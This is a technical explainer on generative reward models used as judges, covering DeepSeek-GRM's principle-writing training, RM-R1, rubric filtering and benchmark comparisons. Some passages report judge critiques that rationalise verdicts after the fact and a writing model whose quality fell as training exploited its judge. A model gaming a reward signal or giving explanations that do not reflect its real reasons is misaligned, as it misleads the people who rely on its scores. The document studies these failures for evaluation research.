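# Generative reward models as evaluators: how evaluation principles are chosen and kept consistent

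## What a generative reward model is and what offline evaluation asks of it

A generative reward model (GRM) is a language model trained to judge other models' answers. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes an assessment, and ends by scoring each answer or naming the better one. Developers built GRMs to supply feedback during training. Evaluators can also use them for offline evaluation, which means scoring a finished model's stored answers to measure that model's performance. The term "judge" covers any language model that evaluates answers, whether or not it was trained to do so.

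### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A short program can check some answers. A unit test runs a model's code, and a script compares the last line of a mathematics solution with the known result. Nobody can write such a program for a request to explain a diagnosis kindly or to review a course before an exam, because many different answers may be good and no reference text exists to compare them with. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that the need for explicit judging standards arises in tasks like these.

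When a reference answer exists, an evaluator should use it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a GRM with 27 billion parameters, and tested it on pairs of answers to questions with checkable results. The model picked the correct answer in 59.8% of pairs without the reference, where guessing would get about half, and in 91.6% with the reference in its prompt. Some narrow tasks also have good metrics. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested a three-year-old, 550-million-parameter translation metric on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark. For translations from English into Chinese, the metric agreed with human raters on 86% of pairs, compared with 80% for the far larger GPT-4o.

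Reward models began as a training tool. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better, producing a preference label. Developers fit a reward model to many of these labels. They then have the model in training produce new answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the model in training so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces human judges at this stage because people could never read so many answers. For years developers mostly used scalar reward models, which output a number and no written judgement, but practice has been shifting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later family of DeepSeek models, describes replacing scalar reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with a generative reward model (GRM) that follows written standards. The model in training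 acts as its own GRM.

### Three kinds of reward model, two scoring patterns

Liu and colleagues sort reward models by their output. A scalar model gives a number, a semi-scalar model gives both a written assessment and a number, and a generative model produces only text, from which a program extracts the score. The scoring pattern is a separate choice. Pointwise judging gives each answer its own score, while pairwise judging picks the better of two.

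One of their published cases shows the difference. A student asks for an expansive review for a behavioural neuroscience exam, explained through analogies or metaphors. Answer 1 has ten short entries that compare the brain to a city and memory to a library. Answer 2 has seven longer ones that compare the strengthening of a connection between neurons to a bandwidth upgrade and the amygdala to a security guard. The preference label favours Answer 2.

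| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.4665 for Answer 1, 0.3209 for Answer 2 | One number, whose sign picks the winner |
| Semi-scalar | A critique of each answer, then a number for each | A written comparison; the probability of the word that names the winner serves as the number |
| Generative | Principles, a critique, and the scores 8 and 9 | A written comparison that ends by naming one answer |

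The figures in the table are real outputs from DeepSeek-GRM-27B and a scalar model that the same team trained on the same base. The scalar model scored the wrong answer higher, and its two numbers don't show why. DeepSeek-GRM-27B first wrote four weighted standards: depth of analogies and metaphors (30%), comprehensiveness (30%), clarity and organisation (20%), and engagement and appeal (20%). It then judged both answers thorough and clear, and rated Answer 2 slightly higher for its more creative analogies. Liu and colleagues chose the case to show their model at its best, so it illustrates the formats but is weak evidence of accuracy.

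Each of those four standards is a principle, or criterion. The principles and their weights form the rubric for this judgement, the written assessment under them is the critique, and the final decision is the verdict. A judge may also reach a verdict on a single principle. Chen and colleagues say a rubric's criteria should be in plain language, have an explicit structure, divide into independent units, and let another evaluator check each one and get the same result. The neuroscience rubric does well on the first two, but "Engagement and appeal" is hard to check and overlaps with the principle on analogies. The output also gives each principle a weight but no score, so a reader cannot recompute the 8 and the 9.

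A pairwise judge cannot rate a single answer, and in its usual form it must name a winner even when two answers are equally good. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score on every run, but a GRM that samples its text may write different principles on a second run and give different scores. An evaluator can use this variation by averaging over several runs, but must also measure how large it is.

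### Notation

Write $x$ for the query, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the answers, $p_1,\dots,p_m$ for the principles, $C$ for the critique and $S_1,\dots,S_n$ for the scores. A GRM that writes its own principles then works in three steps:

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m \sim p_\theta\big(x,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^n\big)$$

$$C \sim r_\theta\big(x,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^n,\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m\big)$$

$$\{S_i\}_{i=1}^n = f_{\text{extract}}(C)$$

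The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the text on the left, given the material in brackets. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which are the same in the first two steps because one model writes both the principles and the critique. The function $f_{\text{extract}}$ is a small program that finds the scores in the text, which are whole numbers from 1 to 10 in DeepSeek-GRM. If the evaluator supplies the principles, the model skips the first step.

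All the answers appear together in the first two steps. A pointwise GRM that receives two answers reads both and writes principles with both in view before it scores each one. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, instead describes reward models as scoring each response independently. In the neuroscience case, Answer 2 received its 9 with Answer 1 also in view, and the same text might have received a 7 beside a stronger answer.

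Liu and colleagues tested something close to this on prompts with several answers each. DeepSeek-GRM-27B identified the best answer about as often when it saw the answers in pairs as when it saw them all at once (62.1% and 62.3% on the helpfulness prompts, 57.5% and 57.0% on the harmlessness prompts). Accuracy figures cannot show whether an individual answer keeps its score from one grouping to another.

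### Where written principles came from

People wrote the first evaluation principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful by using feedback from a model that followed a short list of principles, instead of human labels for harm. They did this partly for openness, because in their view a developer always chooses some set of principles, even if it stays hidden or implicit. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) cut the list to a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value for steering a model. How detailed a principle should be remains an open question.

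Evaluators began using language models as judges at about the same time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed asking a strong model to evaluate chatbots, and reported that it agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That judge gave one overall verdict, while G-Eval, from the same year, had the judge score separate dimensions of quality. Hand-written standards later became more detailed and more expensive. For HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

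Few evaluators have the resources to do that for one subject, let alone for every subject a general model handles. Liu and colleagues also objected that fixed, hand-written lists are narrow, inflexible and possibly biased. They trained DeepSeek-GRM to write new principles for each query, rewarding it when its scores matched the preference labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) credits that work with inspiring later models, including RM-R1, which learned from examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning.

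### The proposal to use a GRM as an offline evaluator

Liu and colleagues' April 2025 paper is mostly about training and about spending more computation on each judgement. Among future directions, they briefly suggest that DeepSeek-GRM could be used for offline evaluation. An evaluator would collect the principles from every judgement in which one model's answer loses to another's. The result would be a readable list of the losing model's weaknesses. In the neuroscience case, it would include unimaginative analogies for the model that wrote Answer 1.

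They ran no experiment on the idea, but its appeal is clear, since a developer who learns only that a new model averages 7.9 and its rival 8.2 doesn't know what to fix. A GRM's main practical drawback is also less serious in offline evaluation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that writing out a judgement takes far longer than computing a number, which hampers large-scale use in training. The delay matters less when scoring a few thousand stored answers once.

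The weak point is the assumption that a stated principle is the real reason for the verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) disputes this for models trained only on the final preference. Such a model may prefer the right answer even though its intermediate judgements are weak or unsupported, in which case its critique is a rationalisation. Even a sensible principle can be misapplied. In another case published by Liu and colleagues, a user wanted live cryptocurrency prices, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B credited one answer with accurate prices although it had no means of looking them up. An evaluator who compiled weaknesses from that judgement would have listed accuracy as a weakness of the other model, which had admitted that it lacked live data.

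### From training signal to measuring instrument

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job for different ends, and that researchers on each side rarely read the other. The different ends still impose different demands, and comparability is where they part most sharply. Training can do without a fixed scale. The usual way to fit a scalar reward model $r$ is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ at

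$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Now add a constant $c(x)$ to every score for the prompt $x$. It cancels in the subtraction and the probability stays the same, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves. The preference labels therefore cannot fix $c(x)$, and a score of 0.4665 on one prompt may mean something quite different on the next.

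DeepSeek-GRM gives whole-number scores. When it was trained on prompts with two or more answers, its reward depended only on whether the answer with the best label got the highest score. Scores of 2 and 3 would have earned the same reward as 8 and 9, so the rule does nothing to make an 8 on a neuroscience prompt mean the same as an 8 on a legal one.

The term $c(x)$ cancels when two models answer the same prompts and one scalar reward model scores all the answers, because it enters both averages equally. It does not cancel when the models answered different prompts, when an evaluator compares one model's medical average with its legal average, or when someone sets a pass mark. With a GRM, the scale can also shift between two judgements of the same prompt, because the GRM generates a new rubric on every run.

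Scores from March and September are comparable only if the judge, its instructions and the prompts stayed the same. Similarly, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses against each other, do not share a numerical scale if they come from different judges.

Offline evaluation depends on a judge's accuracy on fixed answers, and their main experiment shows that a less accurate judge can still train a better model. They built judges of five sizes for creative writing. At every size, judges that reasoned in writing before the verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of labelled story pairs than judges that gave the verdict alone. But when the same judges supplied the training signal, the verdict-only judges produced the better writing model in seven of eight matched comparisons. This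 does not show that written reasoning harms training in general, because the researchers also trained the two groups of judges differently, and they used another trained model to decide which writing was better. That model matched reader votes on 79% of story pairs.

Offline evaluation also changes which errors matter. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 55% of prompts and model B on 45%. A judge that reverses 20% of its verdicts at random will credit A with $0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.2 = 53\%$ of wins. A still leads, by a smaller margin, and more prompts will make the ranking more certain. A second judge favours long answers, which B writes. It never errs in A's favour but credits B with a fifth of A's wins, which leaves A with $0.55 \times 0.8 = 44\%$. This judge is wrong on only 11% of prompts, against 20% for the first, but it ranks B above A, and more prompts will make that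 wrong ranking look more certain.

Gehrmann distinguishes segment-level performance, which is getting individual comparisons right, from system-level performance, which is getting the ranking of models right. An evaluator that does well on one does not always do well on the other. He adds that biases in an evaluation become more noticeable as the models being compared become harder to tell apart, and people evaluating models most want help when comparing strong models of similar quality.

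One source of lopsided error affects only judges that were used in training. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a model trained against a judge has had that judge's score as its target. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, a writing model reached a rating of 803 from a separate arbiter, then fell to 501 as training against its judge continued. A developer who relied only on the training judge would have had no independent sign of the fall. Anyone who uses such a judge for evaluation should therefore find out which of the models under test were trained against it.

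Rerunning the judge that likes long answers would not reveal its bias, because it would put B ahead every time. Its verdicts are consistent, meaning that they stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the random sample or the order of the answers, but they lack validity, which is agreement with what the evaluation is meant to measure. An evaluator needs judgements from outside the model, usually from human experts, to test validity.

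## Training a model to write its own principles

Preference labels provide the outside judgement in DeepSeek-GRM's training. In a method they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), Liu and colleagues rewarded the model's whole output, including its principles and critique, when its scores matched the label. They never told it which principles were good. Newer judges have surpassed SPCT's April 2025 results, but later GRMs that write principles still learn mainly from the final verdict.

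### The experiment with filtered principles

Before training a model, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles improve a model's judgements. They used labelled answer pairs from two sets: Chat Hard, the difficult chat comparisons in the benchmark RewardBench, and IFEval, a part of the benchmark PPE in which a program can check whether answers follow the instructions. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times, and the researchers kept the principles whose scores agreed with the label. They then tested GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, each with no principles, with principles it wrote itself, and with the filtered principles from GPT-4o.

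| Accuracy (%) | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no principles | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, its own principles | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered principles | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, no principles | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own principles | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered principles | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that a model's own principles barely help and that filtered ones help significantly. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, since it did slightly worse with its own principles on both test sets, but Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from principles it wrote itself. Writing principles before judging may help a weak judge more than a strong one, though two models and two test sets are too few to establish that.

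The gain from filtering should be discounted more heavily, because the filter used the labels of the same items on which the researchers then tested the models. An evaluator judging new, unlabelled answers cannot filter this way, so the gain is an upper bound on what such a filter would add in practice. The principles can also reveal the label, because GPT-4o wrote them with the answers in view. For instance, a principle that asks for exactly three examples reveals the label when only one answer has three.

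GPT-4o's gains of 1.7 and 1.5 points are small considering that help. Luck may be part of the reason, since a judge that guesses on a hard pair is right about half the time, and when it is right, the filter keeps whatever principles accompanied the guess. Gemma's larger gain combines the effect of filtering with the effect of having a stronger model write the principles.

### Principles as part of the output

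Models did not reliably write useful principles when asked, so Liu and colleagues trained a model to write them. Earlier systems had supplied principles in the prompt. In their method, SPCT, the model writes the principles, critique and scores in one output, so feedback on the scores helps train all three.

DeepSeek-GRM's prompt already lists four general criteria written by its developers: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. Each has descriptions of four score bands. For example, a 9 or 10 for instruction adherence means that the answer follows every instruction. The prompt then instructs the model to add weighted criteria specific to the query, compare the answers step by step, and print the scores in a fixed format. An evaluator who collected only the principles that the model writes would miss the four general criteria.

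### Rejective fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues began training with a stage they call rejective fine-tuning, which taught the model the format. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each training item three times. The researchers rejected every judgement whose scores disagreed with the label, and dropped items that DeepSeek-V2.5 got right all three times because these were too easy.

The model misjudged some items on every attempt, so Liu and colleagues also used hinted sampling, in which the prompt reveals which answer is best. They drew one hinted judgement per item and kept it if its scores were correct. Hints yield training text for hard items, but a model that knows the best answer can work backwards to justify it. The researchers noticed that critiques in hinted judgements sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving the hinted data out of training lowered the fine-tuned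 model's average accuracy from 68.8% to 68.0%, while leaving out the non-hinted data instead lowered it to 67.4%.

The two kinds of sampling produced 186,000 judgements. Liu and colleagues mixed these with 1.07 million ordinary instruction-following examples and trained the base version of Gemma-2-27B on the mixture.

### Reinforcement learning from the final scores

In the next stage the model writes its own judgements and a simple rule grades them. Let $r_i$ be the label value of answer $i$, $S_i$ the model's score for it, and $j$ the answer with the best label. A judgement of two or more answers is correct if the best answer outscores all the others:

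$$S_j > \max_{i \ne j} S_i.$$

A judgement of a single answer is correct if the score equals the label value, $S_1 = r_1$. The reward $\hat r$ is +1 for a correct judgement and −1 otherwise.

In the neuroscience case, where Answer 2 is labelled as better, scores of 8 and 9 earn +1. Scores of 9 and 8 earn −1, as do scores of 8 and 8, because the better answer must score strictly higher. Every training item with several answers had exactly one best answer, so a tie never earned a positive reward. This may have taught the model to find differences where none exist, which matters when an evaluator compares two strong models. Items with one answer came only from questions with checkable solutions, and for these the model had to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

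Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input. The model writes four judgements of an item. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{std}(\hat r)}.$$

If three judgements are right and one is wrong, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right judgement gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Training then makes the text of the right judgements more likely and the text of the wrong one less likely. If all four judgements earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item.

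The same advantage applies to every word of a judgement, so training makes a sound principle less likely if the scores after it were wrong and an irrelevant one more likely if they were right. Over the 237,000 items in this stage, principles that lead to better verdicts should become more likely on average, but the reward never directly measures the quality of a principle or critique. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* demonstrates this risk in an experiment where training on the final verdict alone raised verdict accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93% but lowered accuracy on single principles from 58.62% to 54.28%.

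A second term in the training objective discourages the model $\pi_\theta$ from drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It subtracts $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities the model gives to its text have moved from the reference model's. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty. Liu and colleagues gave no separate reward for correct formatting and relied on this penalty to preserve the format.

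They tried $\beta$ at 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found 0.08 the most stable. With too small a penalty, the model tended to collapse on a few benchmark subsets, such as Chat in RewardBench and Harmlessness in RMB, and showed biases towards other domains. Since 0.08 was the largest value they tried, a larger one might have worked better. An average over many subsets can hide a collapse in one, so anyone who trains or adopts a GRM has reason to check its accuracy in each domain.

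### How much the principles contributed

Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes by removing it and retraining. Their overall score is the average accuracy on RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE, one based on human preferences and the other on checkable correctness.

| Version of DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SPCT | 69.9 |
| No principle generation | 67.5 |
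| Reinforcement learning without the rejectively sampled judgements | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuning only, no reinforcement learning | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning on general instruction data only | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning without general instruction data | 63.3 |

Writing principles raised the model's overall score by 2.4 points. The effect was largest on RewardBench, where accuracy fell from 86.0% to 82.0% without them. On each of the other three benchmarks, the difference was between 1.6 and 1.9 points. Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points to the fine-tuned model and 2.6 to a model trained only on general instruction data. Removing that general data lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 5.5 points, a larger effect than that of anything specific to judging.

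Training data from outside the target domain helped too. When Liu and colleagues removed all the training data drawn from a set of mathematics problems, accuracy on Chat Hard dropped from 78.3% to 70.4%. The subjects of a GRM's training data therefore aren't enough to predict where it will be strong.

The scalar model from the neuroscience case, which the researchers trained on compatible data, scored 68.6% overall, 1.3 points behind DeepSeek-GRM. It led by 66.7% to 59.8% on answers with checkable correctness but trailed by 57.9% to 69.0% on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek-GRM's advantage was more in scoring evenly across domains than in being more accurate in all of them. GPT-4o, with no such training, scored 71.3%, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B passed it only when the researchers combined several judgements per item and used another model to discard weak ones.

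### Giving the principles to another model

If trained principles are good standards, another judge should be able to use them. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the principles that DeepSeek-GRM-27B had written for Chat Hard and IFEval. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% on Chat Hard and from 56.0% to 58.3% on IFEval, slightly higher than with its own filtered principles. DeepSeek-GRM wrote its principles without access to the test labels.

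DeepSeek-GRM-27B did worse with the filtered principles from GPT-4o than with its own, scoring 77.0% and 58.5% rather than 78.3% and 59.8%, even though the filter had used the labels. Training seems to have fitted the model's critiques to the kind of principle it writes. Anyone who replaces a GRM's principles with a set that looks better should therefore measure its accuracy again.

Liu and colleagues describe the principles as robust and transferable, but their evidence comes from one recipient model, GPT-4o, which gained about two points. DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers before it writes principles, so its choice of principles may have helped GPT-4o by revealing which answer DeepSeek-GRM favoured. GPT-4o's accuracy ended up close to DeepSeek-GRM's own, which is consistent with either sound principles or such a hint. Testing principles written from the prompt alone would separate these explanations,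 because they could not hint at a winner.

The transfer result still supports separating the writing of principles from the critique. Liu and colleagues suggest generating principles ahead of time and storing them, then leaving the critique to a GRM, a set of rules or some other system. In offline evaluation, this would let a person read the principles before any judge applied them.

### Where a sensible rubric still fails

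Liu and colleagues present the cryptocurrency case as an example of failure. The user had complained that the prices in an earlier table were wrong. Answer 1 noted the lack of live data and explained how to research coins, while Answer 2 gave a new table of prices. DeepSeek-GRM-27B wrote six weighted principles and critiqued the answers as follows.

| Principle | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
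| Real-time price accuracy | 30% | Lacking | Good |
| Guidance on analysis techniques | 20% | Good | Poor |
| Table update | 15% | Lacking | Good |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | Good | Poor |
| Risk disclosure | 10% | Included | Included |
| Resource recommendations | 10% | Included | Included |

The model gave Answer 1 a 7 and Answer 2 a 5, but the preference label favours Answer 2. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the model's inability to check live data and to weights that may be unbalanced. The scores also do not follow from the rubric. In the table, Answer 2 did well on principles worth 45% and Answer 1 on principles worth 35%, with the remaining 20% shared. If a good mark and a bad mark count the same under each principle, the model's own weights favour Answer 2, so a reader who relied on them would misunderstand the verdict.

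The label is also debatable, because many people would prefer the answer that admitted it had no live prices. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten errors per benchmark and found a few cases where the human reviewer disagreed with the label. They judged the principles correct in most cases. The errors came mainly from the critiques, which failed on complex answers, on tasks such as counting and pattern matching, and where the model lacked expert knowledge.

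A programming case also shows a sensible principle followed by a faulty critique. The user wanted a JavaScript function for a number sequence. Answer 2 was correct, and Answer 1 added an unwanted term in one line. In one judgement, DeepSeek-GRM-27B gave correctness a sensible weight of 40%, but then wrote that both answers contained a mistake and scored each of them 8. It also scored the answers on the four general criteria in its prompt instead of the four principles it had just written. Two further judgements, with the answers in reverse order, favoured the correct program.

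These cases weaken the proposal to list a model's weaknesses by collecting principles from the comparisons it lost, because a principle can appear in the rubric without affecting the score, and a correct answer can lose marks under it.

### RM-R1

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) appeared a month after SPCT and uses the same basic reward, +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. It differs in how the model learns to judge before reinforcement learning. Chen, Li and colleagues gave stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pairs of answers along with the label and asked for a reasoned justification of the preferred one. They then trained Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate about 8,700 of these texts, a process called distillation. Because the stronger models saw the label, all of these examples are hinted in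 Liu and colleagues' sense and carry the same risk of arguing backwards.

RM-R1 is a pairwise judge that first sorts the prompt into one of two types. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights, and uses the rubric to compare the answers. For mathematics, code and other multi-step reasoning, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its own solution. It treats the two types differently because a rubric item such as "correctness, 40%" does not help a judge that can't work out which answer is correct.

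Chen, Li and colleagues built up the 32-billion-parameter version in steps and tested each step on RewardBench. The original model scored 85.8%, and plain reinforcement learning raised that to 89.5%. Telling the model to write rubrics or solutions before judging added 0.6 points, sorting the prompts added 0.7, and distillation added 0.6, for a final score of 91.4%. The gain from rubrics is much smaller than the 4.0 points that DeepSeek-GRM lost on RewardBench without principle generation. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the base models, data and output formats all differ, but neither result is evidence that written principles account for most of a GRM's accuracy.

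Chen, Li and colleagues showcase RM-R1 by having it compare two answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. A version without distillation had preferred one answer for its long, tidy list, but RM-R1 preferred the other. The researchers credit RM-R1 with spotting factual errors in the list, including "vision loss", but sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause loss of sight. RM-R1's emphasis on accuracy was sensible for a medical question, and it reached the verdict its developers wanted, but it based that verdict partly on a false claim.

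### What the 2026 successors changed

Several successors are designed to match the form of the judgement to the task. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Mix-GRM, on two kinds of example. For preference questions, they sampled several judgements, merged their principles, and removed duplicates and the rarest principles. For correctness questions, they used at most about three principles and based the critique on a worked solution.

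Training on the mixture worked better than training on either kind of example alone. Compared with training on ordinary critiques, training only on the many-principle examples raised accuracy on preference tasks by 1.1 points but lowered it on correctness tasks by 2.0. Training only on the worked-solution examples lowered preference accuracy by 2.3 points and raised correctness accuracy by 0.6. The mixture raised both, by 1.8 and 1.3 points respectively. Reinforcement learning on final labels then strengthened the model's tendency to use each form on the tasks where it worked. A longer rubric can therefore make a judge worse on factual or technical prompts.

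Other successors address the lack of a check on principles and critiques. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes Proxy-GRM, which judges answers about images as well as text. Its training rewards correct verdicts and rubrics that a separate proxy model can verify. Proxy-GRM is therefore trained to write rubrics that transfer to another model, whereas Liu and colleagues tested transfer only after training.

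*EnGRICH* (2026) assesses the GRM's critique. One language model reads the task and both answers, then writes up to five decisive points that a good critique should address, each tied to evidence in the answers. A second model checks how the critique addresses them. It doesn't see the GRM's final choice, so a correct choice can't make a poor critique look better. The check is only as reliable as the points the first model writes.

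The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Writing-Zero as an adaptation of SPCT to judging creative writing.

### Where these models stand now

Much of the evidence for SPCT and RM-R1 comes from RewardBench, which no longer separates good judges well. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on it as close to saturation. Newer comparisons use RewardBench 2, a harder successor; RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores style; and JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness.

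On these, the 2025 models trail newer general models not specially trained as judges. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared RM-R1 with Qwen3.5-27B, a general model of similar size prompted to judge. It also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a small scalar model, and the paper's own system, Skill-RM, which lets Qwen3.5-27B consult a stored bank of rubrics, checklists and checking tools.

| Score | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
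|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM on Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

Accuracy alone does not justify written principles, since the scalar model gives no reasons yet nearly matches the best system in the table with less than a third of the parameters. Ready-made standards did not always help either. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues pasted the stored resources into Qwen3.5-27B's prompt, its average over the three benchmarks fell from 83.9 to 81.0, but it rose to 86.2 when the model could open the ones it needed.

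Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on RewardBench 2. DeepSeek-GRM-16B, a smaller relative of the 27-billion-parameter model, scored 56.0%. A 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 61.4%, and Mix-GRM scored 77.5%. Two general models did much better, with Google's Gemini-3-Flash at 91.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 92.1%. These figures are accuracies on pairs, so they aren't comparable with the scores in the table above.

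RM-R1's weakest result is on IF-RewardBench, where a judge ranks answers by how well they follow instructions. Scores are Kendall correlations, which are 1 when the judge's ranking matches the reference ranking and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report average scores of 0.052 for RM-R1, 0.411 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.513 for Gemini-3-Flash. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger general model from the generation on which RM-R1 was built, scored 0.048. RM-R1's low score is therefore probably due more to the age of its base model than to its training method. Anyone choosing a judge should test a current general model with a plain prompt before adopting a GRM from 2025.

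## Selecting principles with preference data

An evaluator can use labelled answer pairs to decide which model-written principles to keep. The filter in the SPCT experiment used the test items' own labels, so its result is only an upper bound. Later methods select principles on one set of pairs and test them on another. They differ mainly in what information the model is given when it writes the principles and what a rubric must do to be kept.

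### How much selection could gain

Most of the rubrics a model writes for itself make little difference. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, starting from the open models Tulu 3 and Qwen3, and gave each one rubrics that its untrained version had written. They used the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is the more polished one. For each pair they measured how far a rubric moved the judge towards the labelled answer:

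$$\Delta = p(l \mid c, r) - p(l \mid c).$$

Here $c$ is the prompt with its two answers, $l$ is the labelled answer, $r$ is the rubric, and $p$ is the probability the judge gives to $l$. For both judges, $\Delta$ was close to zero on most pairs. With Tulu 3, harmful shifts clearly outnumbered helpful ones.

The average hides large differences between rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 rate each from 1 to 5. They then tested the judges on 300 pairs that each had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad rubric (rated 1 or 2).

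| Accuracy (%) | No rubric | Random rubric | Bad rubric | Good rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 49.3 | 74.7 |

The measured gains from good rubrics are probably too high, because GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. The losses from bad rubrics are a clearer warning. Bad rubrics also make human judges less accurate. In *RubricBench* (2026), human judges were right 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% with model-written ones.

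### A worked example of the filter

Suppose an evaluator wants principles for the prompt "How should I treat a small burn from a hot pan?" and has five pairs of answers, each with the preferred answer labelled. A model proposes four principles. A judge then compares the two answers in each pair four times, once with each principle. In the table, "right" means the judge picked the preferred answer. Agreement is the share of right verdicts, with a tie counting as half a right verdict.

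| Principle | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tells the reader to cool the burn under running water | right | right | right | tie | right | 90% |
| B. Puts the correct treatment first | right | right | right | tie | right | 90% |
| C. Has a warm, reassuring tone | wrong | right | wrong | tie | wrong | 30% |
| D. Explains every step in detail | right | right | right | right | tie | 90% |

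A threshold of 60% keeps A, B and D and removes C. B is redundant because its verdicts match A's on all five pairs. If each principle gets one vote, A and D pick the labelled answer for every pair, and adding B does not change the result.

Most published filters test the whole rubric at once. Such a filter would also have kept C here, because A, B and D outvote it wherever C is wrong, so the four principles together favour the labelled answer in every pair.

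D is a more serious problem, since it passes even when the judge tests it alone. Suppose the labelled answer was also the longer one in pairs 1 to 4, and the answers in pair 5 were equally long. D could then score 90% just by rewarding length. Suppose the evaluator then compares two new models that both always mention running water straight away, one in 80 words and the other in 400. A and B tie on every pair, so D alone decides the comparison, and the 400-word model wins. This problem can't be detected from the old labels, because length and quality went together in the old answers.

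With so few pairs, a principle can also pass by luck. One that picked answers at random and never tied would meet the 60% threshold half the time on five pairs, about 10% of the time on 50, and about 0.3% on 200.

### Contrasting good and bad answers

A developer can show a model a better and a worse answer and ask how they differ, rather than ask it what a good answer needs. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this by giving GPT-4.1-Mini each prompt with its answers and their labels. The model listed the prompt's explicit requirements as "hard rules". It then looked for specific differences between the answers and restated each as a general principle, leaving out the answers' facts, names and topics.

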